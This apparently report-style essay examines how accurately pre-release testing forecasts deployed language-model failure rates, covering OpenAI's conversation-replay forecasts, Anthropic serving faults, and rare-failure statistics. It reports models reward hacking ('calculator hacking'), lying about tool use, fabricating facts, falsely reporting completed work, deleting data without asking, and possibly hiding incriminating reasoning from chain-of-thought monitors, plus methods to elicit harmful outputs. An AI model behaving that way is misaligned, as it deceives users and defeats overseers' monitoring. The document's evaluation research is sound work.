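Memory is harder to copy because it builds up through use. A company could give a new model an older model's notes from past sessions, if users permit it, but the notes the new model will make over its first months don't exist yet. Even memory within a session can depend on how people use the product. In March 2026, Anthropic intended Claude Code to delete old reasoning only once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn, so the model lost its record of why it had made earlier edits. An automated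 test without a pause of more than an hour would never trigger the bug.

The bug also shows how easily a tester can have the wrong scaffold. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the problem in most command-line sessions, including those in which staff tested the public version. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the version that customers get. In March, the company had also lowered the default amount of reasoning after internal tests suggested that this would reduce quality slightly and make waits much shorter. Users judged the loss differently, and the company reversed the change a month later.

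### Three faults in serving Claude

A deployed model can behave differently even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in the quality of its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025 to three faults in the systems that served them.

The first was in routing. From 5 August, some short requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. After a routine change to load balancing on 29 August, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than the overall share suggests.

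The second fault began on 25 August. A wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so English answers could contain Thai characters and code could contain obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

The third fault arose when Anthropic changed its code for choosing tokens and exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company did not report what share of requests the second or third fault affected.

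Anthropic's tests did not show the decline that users were reporting. The company explained that its evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a bad token does not always lead to a bad final answer. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

The first fault would probably have been hard to detect in its early weeks. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and all of them failed, a test score would fall by at most 0.8 points. That is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points on a 1,000-question test where the model scores 80%. A test that bypassed the faulty routing would not have shown the drop at all.

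### Exact and statistical copies

A tester needs an exact copy of the served system to predict one particular output. Every layer must match, along with the random draws, and the arithmetic must match closely enough to give the same token at every step. A statistical copy is enough to predict a failure rate. It has to fail as often as the deployed system on each kind of request, but its individual outputs can differ. In the Feynman experiment, nobody could have predicted which eight answers would contain "New York City", but another thousand requests under a similar load would probably produce a similar number of them.

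Because the claims in a safety case are mostly about rates, testers need the right system prompt, sampling settings, routing and filters, each of which can change how often the agent fails. They don't need to know who else was using the server when an engineer sent a request.

A defender of testing might say that the remaining differences average out over enough runs. For n independent runs, the expected squared error in predicting the deployment rate is

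(R_dep − R_test)² + R_test(1 − R_test)/n

More runs shrink the noise in the second term but leave the fidelity gap in the first unchanged, as the example of the missing time-outs showed. Pape and colleagues make the same point about differences between serving programs. They repeated each measurement with twelve random seeds, and Ollama scored 61.87% every time. A tester who had only Ollama would have seen a stable result that was almost 17 points below the reference. Williams and colleagues suspect that a difference between their sampling software and ChatGPT's was the main reason their test environment didn't match real use, and they have since fixed that difference.

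Averaging over noise also gives the right result only if the test has the same mix of noisy conditions as deployment. In the Feynman experiment, server load mostly changed the wording of an answer. In Anthropic's third fault, some batch sizes triggered a serious error, so testers who sent requests one at a time might never have seen it, however many they sent. In response, Anthropic began running quality tests continuously on its production systems. A company can also test an unreleased model through its own production systems. This would copy many of the layers at once, but the company would still have to reproduce the load that real users will create.

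## Replaying past conversations with the new model

A test that runs a candidate model through the real serving software still needs requests to send it. A company with a popular product can take these from its records. In a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation, researchers take past conversations with an older model, remove one of its replies, and have the candidate model write a new one in its place. D_test, the mix of conditions in the test, is then a sample of D_dep from a few weeks or months earlier.

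In December 2025, three of the method's developers described an earlier version called production evaluations. Williams and colleagues took their categories of misaligned behaviour from that work, with small refinements. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, OpenAI credits its earlier research with predicting whether failure rates would rise very sharply. The work published in June 2026 also forecasts the rates themselves.

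### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user sent GPT-5.2 five messages in one conversation, and OpenAI is now considering whether to release GPT-5.4. The researchers first draw user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic. If they draw this user's third message, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, which is called the prefix, and delete the rest.

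GPT-5.4 then reads the prefix and writes the next reply, in software meant to resemble the real product. Third, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and the researchers add any they care about to their list. Fourth, they finalize the instructions for a grader, a language model that labels each reply, and use the share of replies in each category as the forecast. If the company releases the model, they finally run the same grader on real conversations with it and report how far off the forecasts were.

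Write r_c(X → Y) for the rate of misbehaviour c when model X answers prefixes from conversations with model Y, and r_c(X) for the rate when people use X itself. The method assumes that

r_c(X) ≈ r_c(X → Y)

The forecast for GPT-5.4 is r_c(5.4 → 5.2). The model before the arrow writes the reply, and the prefix comes from a conversation with the model after the arrow.

Williams and colleagues mostly measure accuracy by multiplicative error. For two rates r₁ and r₂, this is

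max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

If the true rate is 20 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 10 and 40 both have an error of 2, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1. This ratio would be infinite if one of the rates were zero, so the researchers calculate the rate for K cases in N replies as (K + ½)/(N + 1). Zero cases in 200,000 replies then gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

They prefer a ratio to a difference because they mainly want to know whether a harm will be several times more common than expected. A forecast that is too low by 30 per 100,000 replies is a small error if the behaviour occurs 300 times in 100,000, but a serious one if it occurs 35 times, which is seven times the forecast of 5.

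### The test on GPT-5 models

The experiment used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4's deployment, and about 200,000 each came from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply. GPT-5 served only as a starting point, which left three releases to forecast.

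A grader based on GPT-5 looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool call or claiming to be working in the background. The grader labelled only the last reply in each conversation, so the rates are per reply.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were made after the real rates existed. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before any team member looked at the outcomes. Knowledge of the results therefore could not have influenced the main forecasts, although they were registered after launch.

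Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing set of difficult test prompts, real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. That set covers only nine of the disallowed-content categories. The other method assumed that the new model would fail as often as the old one had.

### Forecasting the direction of change

Developers deciding whether to release a model may only need to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Thirteen of the disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven. The simulation was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 but the observed rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

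The comparison covers only thirteen cases, and three of the difficult prompts' six misses have the same cause. None of the models produced extremist content in response to those prompts, so the test predicted no change in extremism at any of the three releases, and Williams and colleagues counted each of these ties as wrong. Leaving out extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven of ten. A small set of chosen prompts can't detect a change in a failure it never provokes, so the ties reveal a real weakness. But they also make the difference between the methods look larger than it was in the other categories.

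When small changes are also counted, predictions from the simulation were right in 20 of 27 cases, and those from the difficult prompts in 16. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right on 84% of large changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% figure (12 of 13) right after introducing the 20 categories, but that figure covers only disallowed content.

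### Forecasting the rates

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories at each of three releases), the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates was 0.91. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

A high correlation is easy to get here, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. Across the 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts have a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 with the published rates for GPT-5.4. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates without any simulation would have given about 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 either way.

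These six categories include three where the simulation did better than the old rate and three where it did worse. Rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of the forecast | Error of reusing the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
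| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The team's main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the old rates. To test it, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. For a forecast p and K cases in N replies, the score is

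−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N

and lower is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so the test gave no support to the hypothesis. The score gives common failures more weight, and a 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts therefore cost the simulation more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Together, those two losses outweighed its largest gain, on lying about tools.

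Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes the old rate a hard prediction to beat. The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is some evidence that the simulation helps most when a rate has changed, and developers most need to know about those cases.

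But before release, nobody knows which rates will change. A developer can see only where the forecast differs from the old rate. In six categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of about two or more. The forecast was closer to the outcome than the old rate was in three of the six. At least for this release, forecasting a large change was no more reliable than assuming no change.

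The simulation did better against difficult prompts, predicting failure rates more accurately in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but this evidence is weaker than it first appears. The researchers had to convert scores on difficult prompts into predicted failure rates for ordinary use. For each category, they fitted a line relating the logarithms of earlier models' scores to the logarithms of their real failure rates, and they had only three models to fit it to.

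Before corrections, that result had been eight of nine, with a p-value of 0.006. The team then found a programming error that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. It also found that someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rates look worse too. Because the team found and corrected these errors after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues say the p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmation. The forecasts registered in March, the only ones actually made before the release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

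### Calculator hacking

The behaviour behind the largest miss first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model would use its browser tool to do a sum, then act as if it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to do something that training rewards but its developers did not intend.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can reveal a new kind of failure. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour. The prefixes came from conversations with GPT-5, which did not behave this way, so the audit was detecting something new rather than something already in the records. However, the behaviour was fairly common in GPT-5.1, and they accept that one success is limited evidence that the audit would find other new failures.

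The same replies can be used for both the audit and the forecast, and the method can succeed at one while failing at the other. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the prediction implied a drop of more than four-fifths. The actual rate rose to 35.2, more than triple GPT-5.2's rate and about 20 times the prediction.

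A forecast like this could do harm if developers used it to decide which problems to fix. A team that believed calculator hacking was disappearing would have little reason to spend time on it before the release. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Separating the sources of error

There are two main ways for a forecast to go wrong. The test software may differ from the real product, which they call environment error. Or the conversations people have with the new model may differ from those they had with the old one, which is prefix error. To separate the two after GPT-5.4's release, the team replayed the model on prefixes from its own conversations. This gives three rates to compare:

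r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4)/r(5.4)]

The left side is the forecast divided by the outcome. In the first bracket, the model and test software are the same and only the prefixes differ, so this factor measures prefix error. In the second, the prefixes come from GPT-5.4's own deployment both times and only the environment differs.

The two factors can cancel each other out, as the harder practice tasks and the missing time-outs did for the coding agent. An accurate forecast for one release is therefore weak evidence that the forecast for the next will be accurate.

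In the categories with the worst forecasts, most of the error came from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. If old prefixes account for a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, the environment must account for a factor of at least about eight. So even on GPT-5.4's own conversations, the test software produced calculator hacking no more than about an eighth as often as ChatGPT did.

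This is encouraging for the method because a company can change its test software, as OpenAI has since done with its sampling software, but can't make users behave as they did last year. Tools whose results depend on outside systems are harder to reproduce, so the researchers have begun using a second language model to simulate their results.

But the estimate of 2.5 comes from a single release and a pair of models that people used in much the same way, so it is weak evidence about a model whose abilities change what people ask for. Prefix error may also depend on which weeks the prefixes come from. Within one deployment, the typical category varied more from week to week than between successive models. Williams and colleagues conclude that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations, though they note that OpenAI was also changing the system prompt and other settings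 during those weeks.

The full three-way comparison needs the new model's own conversations, so it is possible only after release. Before release, a developer can replay the old model on its own past conversations and check whether the simulation reproduces the failure rate seen in use. If the old model failed 10 times per 100,000 in use and five times in replay, the simulation halves the rate. A new model that fails 15 times in replay might then fail 30 times in use. This correction works only if the simulation affects both models equally. That may well not be true of a behaviour such as calculator hacking, which depends on how a particular model has learned to use a particular tool.

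### What one replayed reply leaves out

Each replay stops after one reply, so the user never responds to the new model. The earlier replies in the prefix also come from the old model. Suppose GPT-5.2 tended to refuse a certain request at once, while GPT-5.4 tends to ask why the user wants the information. Many users would answer with a plausible story, and GPT-5.4 might then comply. In the recorded conversations, users change the subject after the refusal and hardly ever tell such a story, so replay would almost never put GPT-5.4 in the situation where it fails.

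Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but it did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This suggests that the extra turns made little difference for ordinary ChatGPT conversations with these models. But simulating several turns also requires simulating the user, and an unrealistic user could cancel out the benefit. OpenAI still lists longer simulations as a possible way to improve the method.

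New uses are a more basic problem, because people may give a more capable model tasks they never tried with the old one. The records contain no prefixes for these tasks, or for tools the company adds at launch. News events and school terms also change what people ask. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic and warn against reading the results as evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do.

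Some existing uses are missing too. The main experiment covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out:

- temporary chats and conversations with attached files
- business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI's own employees
- other companies' software that reaches the models through OpenAI's programming interface
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent

These gaps are unlikely to be random. A person may turn on a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive. The rates in the experiment describe the traffic that remained after this filtering. That traffic would not have included the coding agent that deletes the wrong files.

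The count also depends on the grader. Checking forecasts against outcomes tests the simulation, but it can't show that the grader is right, because the same grader scores both. Suppose a model fabricates facts in 10 replies per 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags another 20. The forecast and the later check would both come out at 30. If a new model then fabricated twice as often, the measured rate would rise only from 30 to 40.

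OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.5 suggested that the model would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. But OpenAI thought that its software for removing personal details from the records might be creating false alarms, and that it might be affecting the two models differently, which would distort even the comparison between them.

Many of the deception categories also require the grader to read the model's chain of thought. The team counts a fact as fabricated if the model presents it as true while its reasoning indicates that it isn't. If a future model left such signs out of its reasoning, the measured rate would fall in both replay and deployment, and the forecast would look accurate even though the behaviour continued.

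### Replaying public conversations

OpenAI can't simply hand its users' conversations to outside researchers. To find out whether outsiders could use the method without those conversations, the company tried it on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The conversations came from people who were given free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after agreeing to let anonymised transcripts be published.

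Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used the results to predict which of two models would do better in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but only weak evidence for choosing between two models.

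Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Such estimates can separate common failures from very rare ones but are far too imprecise to show that a rate has doubled. Replaying WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in actual use, although the conversations took place long before that model existed.

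The estimates' errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely connected with agents and tools as for the rest. This is to be expected with data this old, since few people in 2023 were asking ChatGPT to carry out long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outside researchers also can't read the models' full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the deception categories from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main experiment, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. A grader that sees only a confident answer has little evidence of whether the model was sure.

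Public conversations allow comparisons between companies, which private records don't. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models in both studies, the ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. This could mean that everyday failures predict serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll think it could also mean that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday failures. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might favour OpenAI's own models, though using an older OpenAI model as the judge produced almost the same ranking.

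### Published forecasts since June 2026

OpenAI now publishes results from replay in its system cards. The April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 estimated that the grader would flag 0.056% of the model's replies as possible harassment. The estimate did not account for the filters and other protections around the model, so the company expected users to see fewer such replies.

In the card it published for GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series, would show 10% less concealed uncertainty than GPT-5.5 and about 30% less false reporting of completed work. The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour and no sign of calculator hacking. OpenAI's earlier experience with GPT-5.4 is a reason to doubt a forecast of zero for that behaviour.

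OpenAI used a loose standard for calling a change significant. On average, one in ten unchanged categories would meet it by chance, and OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories at once. The card also reports a median environment error of 1.5, measured by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. A predicted fall of 10% is much smaller than that error, so it is informative only if the environment distorts both models' results in nearly the same way. OpenAI compared two simulations to remove some of this distortion, but the comparison does not show how much remains.

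The same card should have been the first chance to check the published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had changed its simulation software so much since April that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. It promised to prioritize such checks in future. Improving the method thus interfered with the fifth step, the step that would show outsiders whether the improvements had worked.

A separate replay of coding sessions inside OpenAI was more informative. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. When staff used the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. Some of the prefixes came from an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which probably made the forecast easier than if they had all come from an older model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6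 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* drew on these findings.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. That finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and other tests in the card suggest that Astra does respect limits better. Still, if the monitor relied on the chain of thought, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the drop in flags could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

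Nearly all the evidence about the method's accuracy comes from OpenAI, which developed it. The company holds the conversations, runs the graders and decides which forecasts to publish. Its openness about the failed hypothesis and the corrections makes the June results more credible, but outsiders have only the summary rates to recalculate from. Williams and colleagues have asked other AI companies to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour. Those tests would show whether the WildChat results hold beyond ChatGPT.

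## Inputs without limit and failures too rare to sample

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, so any test can cover only a tiny fraction of them. OpenAI's main replay experiment, for example, used about 1.3 million conversations. Even a test that large can miss a failure that occurs on very few prompts, and that failure can still harm people once millions use the model.

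### What the number of inputs does and doesn't prove

Testers can estimate how often an AI system fails from a random sample of its real use, even though there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish that nobody will ever type. Similarly, a polling firm can estimate how a country will vote by asking a few thousand people, and it doesn't need a larger sample for 300 million voters than for three million. The poll's accuracy depends on how many people the firm asks and how it picks them. If the coding agent fails in 1% of real sessions, a random sample of 10,000 sessions will usually give an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the truth.

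There are too many possible inputs to check every one. This matters to anyone facing an attacker, because an attacker looks for the worst input instead of sending a typical one.

Testers also can't safely infer how a system will handle an untested input from how it handled similar ones. An engineer who has seen a beam hold ten tonnes can infer that it will hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testers can't make this kind of inference about software, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

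Language models can be just as sensitive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used another model to reword 309 harmful requests without changing their meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that the open model Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in eight million attempts. For one rewording of that request, the estimate was 28%.

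### The rule of three

Suppose a developer makes n independent test runs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n test runs without failing, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would happen less than one time in 20. After 100,000 clean runs, the upper limit is about one in 33,000. A single failure in n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

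The same calculation shows how many runs a tester needs to find a failure of a given rarity. Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that, for a condition present in one of every 1,000 inputs, 2,996 random tests give a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, and 4,606 give a 99% chance.

The rule assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of deployment inputs, an assumption the missing time-outs violated. It also assumes that the runs are independent. A hundred runs on each of 1,000 prompts give less information than one run on each of 100,000, because runs on the same prompt share its peculiarities. Finally, the rule assumes that the grader detects every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

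Williams and colleagues give an example of a failure that would be too rare for their method, a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. In a simulation of one million, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

or slightly under 10%. For a 95% chance, OpenAI would have to simulate about 30 million conversations, roughly 23 times as many as in its main experiment. Yet a product that handled a billion conversations a day would produce this failure about 100 times a day.

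### Lessons from ultra-reliable software

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. The figure formally excluded software faults, an exemption they considered unreasonable. They defend such a strict requirement by noting that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

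In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test for such a rate. They consider a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which means it runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. A tester with one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure, and one with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

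One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as testers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after testers removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

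Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run the system for 22 times its estimated average time to failure. By the 130th, they had run it for 70 times that average. The bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and removing it helps less.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain confidence in a repair from failure data is to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure. AI developers have the same problem when they retrain a model to remove a bad behaviour, because the old version's clean runs are no longer direct evidence about the new one.

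Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini considered combining test results with other evidence, such as the quality of the engineering. They concluded that this would raise the reliability a developer could justify, but not by enough, and they saw no solution at the time. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing.

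Chat models are easier to test than flight controls in that a developer can run thousands of conversations at once. They resemble an exception that Butler and Finelli allow, for a system that receives inputs rarely in use but that testers can run quickly. If such a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their estimate of a million years of testing falls to 1.3 years. The main limit is then the expense of running the model and judging its outputs. Butler and Finelli warn that judging an output can take longer than producing it.

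The number of test runs needed therefore depends on how rare the failure has to be. If a company can tolerate one failure in 100,000 sessions, 300,000 representative runs without a failure are enough for 95% confidence. If it can tolerate only one in a billion, it needs three billion such runs.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

An ordinary test run shows only whether the model failed. A tester can learn more by estimating the probability that the model will fail on each prompt, even if it hasn't failed yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

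These probabilities are often small but not zero. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% produced at least one harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues look at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of prompts increases. Write Q(n) for the level that only one prompt in n reaches. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions and large n

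−ln Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−β)

where C and β are constants. On a graph of ln(−ln Q) against ln n, this is a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in a test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Suppose a company tests the coding agent on 1,000 prompts. One prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of the 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent therefore halves, from −8 to −4, between the riskiest prompt in 100 and the riskiest in 1,000. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will fail in 1% of attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 will fail in about 10%. Testing the original 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have found no failures.

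Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts' scores, were too low 72% of the time.

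The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. To save computing time, most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, although a model can give dangerous instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

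The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so it can't make up for the missing time-outs. It also assumes that the ten riskiest prompts already follow the pattern of the far tail. If a much rarer kind of prompt causes the worst failures, the line will miss it.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, which would violate the first assumption. They tested forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts. Forecasting that far from a test of 1,000 prompts would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million or more, and nobody has checked a forecast over that range.

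### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Measuring a tiny elicitation probability by direct sampling takes many answers, since a failure with probability 10⁻⁴ appears on average once in 10,000. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling, an established technique for estimating rare events. They sample from an altered model that fails often, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

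To make the altered model, they add a fixed set of numbers to the original's internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They sample k answers from the altered model, and a judge model marks each as harmful or not. The estimate for the original model is

(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives answer xᵢ, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered model gives it. The judge's verdict h(xᵢ) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the altered model is 5,000 times as likely to give as the original counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

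Suppose the coding agent deletes a folder in one of every 10,000 runs on some request, and an altered version does so in half of its runs. In the simplest case, every deletion has the same weight, 0.0002. If the altered version is run 500 times, about 250 runs contain a deletion, and the estimated rate for the original is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is correct. Running the original 500 times would give only about a 5% chance of seeing any deletion.

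On tests of harmful answers, flattery and invented facts, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the brute-force estimates used 10,000 answers per prompt, so they can't confirm probabilities much below 10⁻⁴. The comparison for harmful requests also left out prompts where brute force found no failures. The paper's smallest estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², therefore depend on the mathematics and the quality of the altered model, and were not checked directly.

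The mathematics holds only if the altered model can produce every answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing the two models' probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. But a possible answer can still be too rare to show up in a sample.

Suppose the coding agent also deletes the folder once in 10,000 runs for a second reason, which is that it misreads a list of files. The alteration makes the agent more willing to obey harmful instructions but less likely to misread the list, so the altered version deletes the folder for this second reason only once in a million runs. A sample of 500 runs will contain no such deletion 99.95% of the time, and the estimate will then be about half the true rate. In the few samples that do contain one, that run has a weight of 100, and the estimate jumps to around 20%. These errors balance over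 many repetitions, so the method is correct on average, but a developer who uses it once will probably get a figure that is too low and see no sign of a problem.

The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning. They give a formula for longer conversations with a simulated user but leave testing it to future work. In a long agent session, the weight given to each run is a product of ratios for thousands of tokens, so a few runs could dominate the estimate.

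Importance sampling estimates the risk for a given prompt, while extreme-value methods extend such estimates to untested prompts. Angell and colleagues combined the two aims by measuring the risk for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and predicting the worst risk among the remaining 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the random split ensured that both groups came from the same distribution, and prompts in deployment may not come from the same distribution as those tested.

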